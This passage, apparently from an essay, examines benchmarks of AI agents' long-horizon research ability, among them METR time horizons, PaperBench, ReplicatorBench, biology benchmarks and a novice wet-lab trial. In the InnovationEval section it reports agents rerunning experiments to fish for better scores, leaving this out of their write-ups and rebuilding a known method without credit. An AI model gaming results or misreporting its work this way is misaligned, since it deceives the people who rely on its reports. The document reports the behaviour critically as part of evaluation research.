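Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve can be written as

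ln(p / (1 − p)) = β ln(h/t)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It falls by the same amount every time the human time doubles.

A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success on tasks of that length, and its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured by how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

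### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.5

METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points are enough to draw its whole curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is 0. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter one, or 3.42 doublings, so each doubling lowers the log-odds by

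1.39 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

A 2,000-hour task is 415 times as long as a task of 4 hours 49 minutes, a difference of 8.7 doublings. The log-odds of success are therefore about −0.41 × 8.7 ≈ −3.6, which gives a predicted chance of success of about 3%.

That figure depends almost entirely on the choice of curve, because no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for survival times, and found that it predicted the results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve did. A Weibull curve through the same two points is

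p = 2^(−(t/h)^0.48)

and at 2,000 hours it gives a chance of about 4 in a million. The two curves agree at 27 minutes and at nearly five hours, but for a year's work they differ by a factor of several thousand. Existing test results cannot show which is closer to the truth.

The logistic fit can also make an agent look less capable of a year's work when it makes fewer mistakes on short tasks. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so occasional failures there make the fit shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. METR checked this on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by changing its results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. On those figures, the predicted chance of finishing a 2,000-hour task, about a year of work, drops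 from between 4% and 5% to less than 1%.

### Where the measurements run out

The January suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first version. Only five of these have measured human times, and the other 26 have estimates. Using the new suite, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that had made all the curves too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in the worked example predate this correction, so even if the logistic shape is right, the model's curve was probably somewhat steeper and its chance of success at 2,000 hours below 3%.

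By then the best models were passing most of the long tasks, so few tasks could show where their limits were. METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Joel Becker, also of METR, told Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. When METR left out the tasks whose text was public, the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

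The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are likely to be overestimated, because a task is more likely to appear among the longest if error has increased its measured length. This tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

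METR published a new task suite on November 20, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the suite adds more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer than any in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is much longer than the 12 hours reached in February, but only a fiftieth of a working year.

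### Seven more doublings

Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or almost exactly seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, agents would have an even chance of completing a 2,000-hour task 28 months after METR's notice of May 2026, in September 2028. At seven months per doubling, this would take 49 months, until June 2030. Starting instead from a horizon of one 40-hour week in November 2026 leaves 5.6 doublings. At the latest rate Faisal gives, one every 3.6 months, these would take about 20 months, until mid-2028.

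Errors in the horizons matter less here than one might expect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It might change more if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test.

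The choice of period makes a bigger difference. METR's January analysis gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At 89 days, the seven doublings would take only 20 months. Recent forecasts of slower progress have been too low. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, and by November the best models had reached a horizon of about a week.

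But a 50% success rate is a low standard for a colleague. On Claude Opus 4.5's curve, the 80% horizon is 3.4 doublings behind the 50% horizon, so at the faster doubling rate it would reach the same length 14 months later. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, though it says measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks.

It is also unclear whether the next seven doublings are as hard as the last seven, which started from 7.5 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to METR's data on 26 AI systems to see how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Elsewhere in the data the relationship was close to a straight line, which is encouraging for the extrapolation.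 But the old suite could not have shown whether tasks become harder for AI in some new way at a month or a year.

### The case for the measure

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the arrival of very capable AI, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The article then criticises the measure's tasks as unrealistic. The trend in time horizons has held for years despite many changes in how companies build models. A horizon gives at least some indication of which tasks to try next, whereas a score of 70% on an ordinary benchmark doesn't indicate how a model will do on harder questions.

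Long tasks also test skills that short ones cannot. METR's typical multi-hour task is like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. An agent that cannot notice and recover from its own mistakes will fail a long task, even if nobody listed recovery as a requirement. A long task therefore tests some skills that nobody has put into words, as switching on the TEA laser does. The time horizon reflects these skills but does not show which one was missing, because a failed run is recorded only as a failure.

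A genuine 2,000-hour task might also test whether an agent can acquire context. METR's human times come from low-context workers, but anyone who worked on one project for 2,000 hours would have to learn its history and quirks, and so would an agent. An agent that completed the whole task from a newcomer's instructions would have shown that it could acquire much of the missing context by itself.

Nobody is likely to build such a test. Timothy Lee points out that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. At the same rate, one attempt at a 2,000-hour task would cost $100,000, and the roughly four attempts METR typically arranges per task would cost $400,000. The results would take a year to arrive, and by then newer models would have replaced the ones METR wanted to test.

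### A newcomer's task and a colleague's work

METR warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do eight hours of an established professional's work, because the professional would finish the same task sooner. If a high-context worker needs a quarter of a newcomer's time, a 16-hour horizon would cover only four hours of that worker's time, and covering all 16 would take two more doublings. The ratio probably varies a lot between tasks. Knowing the project saves little time on a self-contained calculation, but it may save days when the problem is a batch of samples that somebody mislabelled months earlier.

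A human newcomer also gains context over a year of work. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the last remains a low-context worker all year, however long its time horizon, unless someone supplies the context each time or the agent keeps good notes. METR's suite cannot measure how well an agent carries context from one task to the next, because every task is self-contained.

METR has found other gaps between its tasks and ordinary work. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing things that no program can score. In its original time-horizon research, METR found that agents did worse on tasks that were "messier" in such ways. In a 2025 follow-up, it compared automatic scoring with holistic grading, which means judging whether work is usable as a whole, as a colleague would, and agents did substantially worse under holistic grading. Code, for example, can pass every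 test and still be so badly organised that nobody wants to build on it. Much better models have appeared since, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to the size of the gap today.

METR also ran a trial in 2025 in which experienced software developers did some of their work with AI tools and some without. AI tools from early 2025 made them 19% slower, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's work. METR estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of about an hour. So an agent could have an even chance of completing a task that takes a newcomer an hour, while tools of the same generation slowed down people who knew their work well.

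The 2025 trial's result is now out of date. In November 2026, METR's small pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* found that people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. The pilot compared two AI models, whereas the 2025 trial compared working with and without AI tools, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

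METR's November suite tries to test judgement more directly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's own researchers scored them, so the judges were insiders, as in the Imitation Game. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 on these design tasks as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But nobody can express that improvement in hours, and Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to verify.

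In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between METR's chart and real research is enormous. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, a difference of about five doublings in each case. If the gap stayed constant, agents would be able to do real research tasks of any given length about 20 months later than the chart suggests, but Naam thinks the gap is growing.

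Those ratios are uncertain. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and estimated them from a different index of AI capability. Employees may also give their AI systems some tasks that nobody could complete, which would make the internal horizons misleadingly short. Naam responds to both objections. The direction of the result, at least, is credible, because OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier and more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

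### EdgeBench and learning on the job

A time horizon reflects whether an agent finishes a task, but not how much it learns along the way, which may matter more in a year-long project. In July 2026, ByteDance's Seed research team published *EdgeBench*, a set of 134 tasks designed to measure this learning. An agent can work on each task for at least 12 hours. The recorded expert effort averages 57.2 hours per task and reaches 320 hours for the longest. The tasks include scientific problems, large software projects, computer-checked proofs and games. On most of them, no current agent can reach the top score.

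The agent can test its work as often as it likes with its own tools, and it can submit the work to a hidden judge, which returns a score or comments. Its situation is similar to that of the Glasgow physicists, who got a reading from the crystal after every change to the thread and the clamp. By trial and error, the agent can discover things that nobody told it, provided that they affect the score.

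The team gave five models three 12-hour attempts at each task and averaged the results. The average score rose along a smooth curve:

S = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time the agent has spent on the task, S_max is the highest score it would ever reach, and t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that. The curve mirrors METR's logistic curve, because success rises with the agent's time instead of falling with task length. If β is 1, for example, the agent reaches 50% of its ceiling at t_mid, 75% at three times t_mid and 90% at nine times t_mid. Extra time therefore adds less and less to the score, and an agent with a low ceiling will not do much better in a year than in a week.

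Agents also did better with one continuous attempt than with several fresh starts, so they were using what they had learned and not just getting more chances to be lucky. Among models released since September 2025, learning speed roughly doubled every three months. These results are good evidence that agents can gain from experience within a task, which a newcomer to any research group has to do.

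The curve fits the average of many tasks very closely, but it is less helpful for predicting a particular project, because scores on single tasks could stay flat for hours, jump suddenly or go backwards. The forecasts were also short. Using only the first 6.5 hours, the team predicted average scores up to the twelfth hour to within about one point out of 100. That is less than one doubling of time, and getting from 12 hours to 2,000 would take more than seven doublings. The longest runs lasted 72 hours and covered two models on 18 of the tasks.

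Feedback in a research group also differs from EdgeBench's, where a hidden judge already has a way to score the work. The breast-tissue laboratories spent a year with two conflicting results and no agreed answer to check them against. Because EdgeBench's curve tracks the best score so far, it doesn't fall when an agent spoils good work.

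## AI agents asked to reproduce or match a research paper

An examiner can test an agent on months of research without waiting months for the answer by using finished research, with the published paper as the answer key. The agent may have to rebuild the experiments from the text, as the laser builders who had only papers tried to do. It may instead have to reach the paper's conclusions from the raw data, or find a technique as good as the paper's without having seen it. In each case, a lot depends on how much of the original researchers' unwritten knowledge the examiner gives the agent.

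### Rebuilding machine-learning papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce, from scratch, the experiments in 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. An agent received the paper's text and could browse the web, but it could not use the original code. It had to submit a program that would produce the results. The team ran this program on a fresh machine to distinguish real results from numbers the agent had simply typed in.

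The team spent several weeks per paper writing a rubric with one of the paper's original authors. Each rubric is a tree that divides the whole replication into the paper's main contributions, and eventually into single requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these requirements, called leaves. Some leaves are for writing the right code, some for running it successfully, and some for getting a result that matches the paper. Each leaf is scored 1 or 0, and the score at every higher level is the weighted average of the parts directly below it.

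Suppose that a paper has two contributions, and that the first has twice the weight of the second. The first has three equal leaves, and the agent writes the code and runs it but gets the wrong result, which earns 2/3. It never starts on the second. Its score is

(2 × 2/3 + 1 × 0) / 3 ≈ 44%

although it has not reproduced a single result. The partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but a middling score can't be read as the share of a paper that an agent has replicated.

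The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0% with up to 12 hours per paper. Most of the others stopped early, concluding either that they had finished or that they had hit a problem they couldn't solve. When the team removed the option of stopping and told the agents to work piece by piece, the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude's fell to 16.1%. The scores therefore depended partly on the software and instructions around the model. All of these models are now very old, and their scores are only of historical interest.

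The human comparison is less dated. Eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning attempted four of the papers, with three people working on each. They could use AI assistants, and after a week only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. But o1 led at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour. It improved little afterwards, and the humans overtook it only after 24 hours, so a 12-hour test would have ranked it above them. The ranking at 48 hours may not hold over a year of work either.

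### What the clarifications give away

Each agent also received an addendum in which the paper's authors clarified points that were unclear in the text. The human participants had the same addendum. It served much the same purpose as the original authors' replies to the cancer replication team, except that the PaperBench agents did not have to ask for it.

The addendum therefore contains much of what a replicator would otherwise have to get from the authors. Most of this is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which somebody could always have described. Supplying it makes the test fairer, since nobody should fail for lack of a setting that the authors forgot to print. But it also means that the agent doesn't have to notice the setting is missing and ask for it, as a collaborator would.

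An addendum can include only what the authors knew to be important, but the rubrics can help reveal a gap. If an agent passes the leaves for code and for running the experiment but fails the leaf for the result, it has done everything the authors listed and something is still wrong. The British group with the exact copy of a working laser was in this position. The rubric narrows down where the problem is but can't identify the cause, because a missing step, a bug the marker overlooked and a fragile original result would all produce the same pattern.

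An AI model also did the grading, because marking one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours. It agreed with human graders on about 83% of the leaves, so roughly one mark in six was wrong. These errors matter less for an average over thousands of leaves than for a diagnosis that depends on a single leaf.

Running the same agents with and without the addendum would directly test how much the clarifications help. I expect a smaller difference in machine learning than in most sciences, because the whole experiment runs in software and nobody has to make physical judgments, such as how much lard to put on a thread.

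### Replicating social science with new data

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) has agents do more of a replicator's work. The Center for Open Science, a US non-profit, led the project, and Timothy Errington, who worked on the cancer replications, took part. The benchmark uses 39 studies from economics, psychology and other social sciences. Human teams had already tested one claim from each study on new data. Of these claims, 20 met the teams' criteria and 19 did not, so an agent can't do well by assuming that published findings are true.

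The work has three stages. In the first, the agent extracts 24 pieces of information about the claim and the original study, then searches the web for new data that could test the claim. In the second, it writes down its plan in advance (preregistration) and then runs the analysis. In the third, it compares the results with the criteria and decides whether the claim holds up. The agent receives suitable data for the later stages regardless of what it found, so that a failed search does not affect them.

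| Model | Found at least one needed data source | Found all needed sources | Agreed with the human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 30 of 39 |
| o3 | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 26 of 39 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 | 24 of 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 19 of 39 |

An agent that always answered "it replicates" would have agreed with 20 of the 39 verdicts, so GPT-5-mini showed no ability to tell good claims from bad ones, though GPT-5 clearly could. These models are more than a year old, and the result most likely to hold for newer ones is the gap between running an analysis and judging the claim. GPT-5 and o3 both scored about 95% for running the analysis but reached the wrong verdict on 23% and 33% of the claims, respectively. Some errors arose when an agent translated the original code into another programming language and the new code ran smoothly but gave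 different numbers.

The agents scored lowest on the data search. People in a field tend to learn from each other which survey or archive suits a question, so the low scores may reflect a real gap in that knowledge. But Nguyen and colleagues compared the agents' sources with those the human team had used, so an agent that found a different but suitable dataset got no credit.

The plans have the same problem. A paper usually leaves some choices open, such as which cases to exclude or how to combine several survey questions into one measure. An AI judge compared each of the 30 parts of the agent's plan with the human team's preregistration and gave marks for matches. The human team's choices therefore counted as the right answers, even where another competent team might have chosen differently. A test of this kind would accept only one of the 12 combinations of choices in the astronomy example.

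When GPT-5 had the data but no code, it explored the data more and wrote plans that matched the humans' plans more closely, but its verdicts agreed with theirs less often. It may have made coding mistakes, or it may have made defensible choices that led to different verdicts. The score would be the same either way, but a person could use the plan to help tell which happened, because it records what the agent intended before it saw any results.

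The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) announces a further benchmark that will test whether agents handle equally justifiable choices consistently, transparently and with justification. That seems a better target than agreement with one team's choices, since a good colleague can defend a choice and say what would change under a different one.

The 39 studies are also unusually well documented. Nguyen and colleagues kept only those with a clear criterion for success, a replication plan, accessible data and documented code. Many studies in the original collection lacked at least one of these. The selection was necessary for grading, but it excluded the papers whose gaps would have been hardest to fill.

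### Biology without a prescribed method

The company LatchBio has published two benchmarks that give an agent raw or nearly raw biological data and a question, with no instructions on how to answer it. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements of gene activity in single cells. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpatialBench-Long, whose data also include the activity's location in the tissue.

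In one SpatialBench-Long task, the agent has to describe the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to its metastases. The cells carry small genetic edits that they pass on when they divide, so shared edits show which cells are related. The agent must combine the edits with the map of the tissue, pick out the tumour regions, match them to the metastases by ancestry, mark off the closely related part of the tumour and say which groups of genes are more or less active there. It answers from a fixed vocabulary, and a program marks the answer right or wrong, regardless of the method the agent used.

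The teams took their questions from published studies and kept a claim only if they could reproduce it from the data that the agent would receive. They dropped many claims that failed this test. For SpatialBench-Long, they gave the agent roughly the background information a scientist would have when starting the analysis, and removed labels that might reveal the original paper.

At release, the best agent on scBench-Long was Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which passed 16 of 63 attempts (25.4%) across 21 questions. On SpatialBench-Long's 24 questions, three agents, two using GPT-5.5 and one using Gemini 3.5 Flash, tied at 8 of 72 attempts (11.1%). These were leading models in mid-2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. Neither paper gives a pass rate for human biologists, so it is hard to judge how low these scores are.

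An agent can be fairly competent at each step of a task and still have a low pass rate. If the lung tumour task has five steps and an agent gets each one right independently with the same probability q, it passes with probability q⁵. A pass rate of 11.1% then needs a q of only about 0.64, and 25.4% needs about 0.76. This fits what reviewers found in the agents' records. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* reports that agents often found correct intermediate results but failed to combine them into the correct claim.

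The successes were clustered on certain questions, though. Claude Opus 4.8 had three attempts at each of the 21 scBench-Long questions. If every attempt had the same 25.4% chance of passing, it would be expected to pass about 12 questions at least once. It passed only 8, averaging two passes in three attempts on those. A pass was therefore a fairly good sign that the agent could answer that question again, but weak evidence about how it would do on the other 13.

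Anyone who has supervised a student would recognise several of the typical failures. In a melanoma task, agents had to identify the immune cells that were reacting to a tumour. They chose cells with the surface markers that textbooks associate with such a reaction. The data instead pointed to cells that were physically attached to the tumour or to cells presenting its fragments, and that belonged to families that had multiplied. In another task, agents saw that certain genes were more active in tumour cells attached to immune cells, and inferred that the gene activity and the attachment were causally linked. The cells had been sampled only after they were attached, so the data could not show which came first, and no agent passed that question.

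One scBench-Long task tests whether an agent knows when to distrust its materials. The team swapped the labels for single cells and for cells attached to a tumour, but left the measurements unchanged. An analyst who looked closely would see that the labels did not fit. Many agents changed their conclusion back to match the usual biology, or followed the data partway and then claimed too much. Agents also consistently missed swapped labels in the SpatialBench-Long tasks on ageing optic nerves. This is good evidence of a missing skill, because the team altered one thing and knew what a careful analyst would notice, though somebody had to think of the trap in advance.

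Right-or-wrong marking can't show which step failed, so both teams wrote rubrics for the intermediate decisions and had AI models score each run. The judges agreed closely with each other, but their scores were less closely related to success. On SpatialBench-Long, a passing run had a higher rubric score than a failing run about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for first place on final answers but averaged only 46.5% on the rubrics, well below several models that passed fewer questions. All four judges were Anthropic or OpenAI models, and models from the same two companies produced the runs with the highest rubric scores, so the judges may have favored a familiar style of work. They could all share this bias, so their agreement doesn't rule it out.

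SpatialBench-Long gives a more credible diagnosis because its team read 75 of the runs themselves. In 12 the agent missed an important label or check, in 10 it compared the wrong groups, and in 6 it relied on prior knowledge or hints in the vocabulary instead of analysing the data. In others it did most of the work well but chose the wrong answer at the end. The team picked these runs to cover a range of cases, so the counts do not show how common each fault is.

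### Matching a paper the agent had never seen

In all of these tests, somebody has already chosen the question and knows that it has an answer. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, in which agents had to come up with the idea themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a single task based on a paper about Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. SDPO is a way of training a language model further by letting it learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing method, and Epoch compared their improvement with SDPO's:

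share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

Epoch tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper in training. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars and equal to about 16 days on a machine with eight GPUs. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up the answer. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

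Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. The technique also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time, and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%.

After making little progress, both agents repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best score, which made their results look better than they were. Training involves some randomness, so the best of several runs will usually beat the average even if the method is useless. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. Checkhov's habit of repeating a measurement and believing the highest reading was misleading here, because chance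 could push a score up or down.

The agents' records show that both recognised this. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned these runs only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them. The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind the methods. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the reason, a person would have to check everything the agents reported, which removes much of the benefit of using them. Most of the submissions in *Into the Unknown* failed because of the same fault.

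A score of 15% does not show whether the agents lacked a good idea or could not make one work. Newer models that came out while Epoch was finishing the study provided some evidence on this. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and appeared to remember its details. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention SDPO in the write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the original result.

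The most informative result is that giving the agents the paper did not close the gap, so at least part of the difficulty lay in carrying out the idea. The agents may have been missing something the paper left out, but they may equally have given up too soon or written poor code. The SDPO authors could help separate these explanations by looking over a failed attempt, much as the scientist at Origin saw why another laboratory's laser worked.

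InnovationEval has covered only one paper so far, which is very little to generalise from. It also won't stay useful as a test for long, because any new model may have been trained on the answer. Astra even searched its starting files for the term "SDPO". Epoch plans to repeat the method with other papers.

### Is a published paper a fair target?

InnovationEval uses the finished SDPO paper as its human baseline. This is arguably unfair, because a paper shows only the final result of work that may have taken months and included unpublished false starts. Selection makes the comparison even harsher. Suppose that 20 equally good teams look for an improvement of this size, and only one finds it. The successful team publishes, so an agent that scores zero appears to have failed completely, even though it did as well as the typical team.

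I think this reply is right about the 15%. The figure can't show that the agents are worse than an ordinary researcher, who might also fail to invent SDPO on request in two or three weeks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's tests of its own office work, where the standard was the work its staff do regularly.

The reply is a much weaker excuse for the other failures. Agents that were given the paper no longer had to work out how to reach the result, and they still fell short. A hard target also doesn't excuse a misleading account of what happened. The reply applies less to the biology questions too, because the teams had checked that the answers could be reached from the data supplied.

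A fairer design would give people and agents the same problem and the same resources. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) did this with eight open-ended problems in AI research and 24 human experts. To separate judgement from programming, each person or model only designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same AI agent wrote the code for everyone. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best expert attempts. It needed about 43% as much experimental computing to reach the same score, a computing advantage of 2.3, but the size of this lead is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

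This is strong evidence that humans are no longer the only ones who can choose the next experiment in this field, even though that sounds like a thoroughly tacit skill. It is consistent with InnovationEval because the tasks were different. TasteVal set the problem in advance and had another agent do the building, whereas InnovationEval required agents to find a new method and make it work. The two also tested different models. A research group needs one colleague with all of these abilities, or at least needs to know which ones it will have to supply.

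TasteVal also shows how uncertain forecasts from such scores are. Since December 2025, the performance of leading models has doubled every 3 months when measured by computing advantage, but every 14.6 months when measured by final score. If both trends continued for a year, the first measure would rise 16-fold and the second would less than double.

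## Written troubleshooting tests and novices at the laboratory bench

The agents in InnovationEval and TasteVal did all their work on computers. Biologists must also handle tiny volumes of liquid, keep cells alive and notice when a culture looks wrong, tasks on which a language model can only give advice. AI companies test this advice largely with written questions, partly because they worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. By early 2025, the best models were outscoring virologists on such questions. That summer, the research non-profit Active Site put 153 novices in a laboratory and gave half of them access to models of the same generation. Access made no clear difference to how many finished the work.

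### Questions about experiments that went wrong

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to reduce biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. It measures how well people or models can troubleshoot complex virology procedures. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, which the test's makers developed with 57 virologists. The answers are hard to look up. According to *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their specialities.

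Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the virology questions without images more than quadrupled over that period.

Newer models have stayed ahead of the experts. OpenAI's system card (a safety report) for GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, includes question sets called "Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting" and TroubleshootingBench. SecureBio also tested the model before its release. The model beat every human expert's score on written tests of biological knowledge. The results were less conclusive when it had to carry out tasks as an agent, where it did well but no better than models already available.

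Despite the test's name, the questions in "Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting" have an answer key, so they can cover only what somebody has already worked out, as is true of the tasks in AARRI-Bench. That can still include knowledge that people used to pass on by word of mouth.

A high score also does not show that whoever earned it can do the work. The virologists who averaged 22.1% presumably know how to run a virology experiment, while o3 scored twice as high without ever having done laboratory work. The model may do better because it has read about failures in thousands of laboratories, whereas a virologist has seen those of only a few. Knowledge gained from reading is closer to interactional expertise than to skill at the bench. Developers do not claim that a high score demonstrates practical ability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which places a new model among the best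 on the virology test, describes the test as a measure of knowledge and not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

Beam's developers used a version of the test with 279 questions and left out the 172 that require images. The remaining 107 do not test whether a model can recognise a problem by looking, which is the closest a written test comes to measuring ostensive knowledge.

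A written question also helps whoever answers it by including relevant details. An examiner who turned the Glasgow group's sapphire experiment into a troubleshooting question would probably mention the long thread, which would remove the mismatched salience that had held the physicists up.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports Active Site's trial of people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and language models. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025.

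The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the last few weeks of the study.

The participants had no teacher and no protocol. For each task, the team gave them a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included things they did not need. They could try as many times as they liked, watch videos and read forums, but they could not ask another person for help. Their situation was therefore much like that of the laser builders who had only written sources, except that half of the participants could also question a model. A telephone call had helped some of the laser builders, and the trial tested whether a model could help in a similar way.

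Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard. The success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* are low for most of the tasks:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive and growing (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
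| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The prespecified main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so, as did five in the other group. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

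The clearest sign of help was in cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group (P = .025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. But cell culture was one of four tasks that the team tested separately, without adjusting for the number of tests. If the models had no effect and the four tests were independent, at least one would have a P-value of .025 or lower about 10% of the time (1 − 0.975⁴). The team also tested only for a benefit, which makes a low P-value easier to get. The models probably helped a little with cell culture, but the evidence is not strong.

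### What nine successes can show

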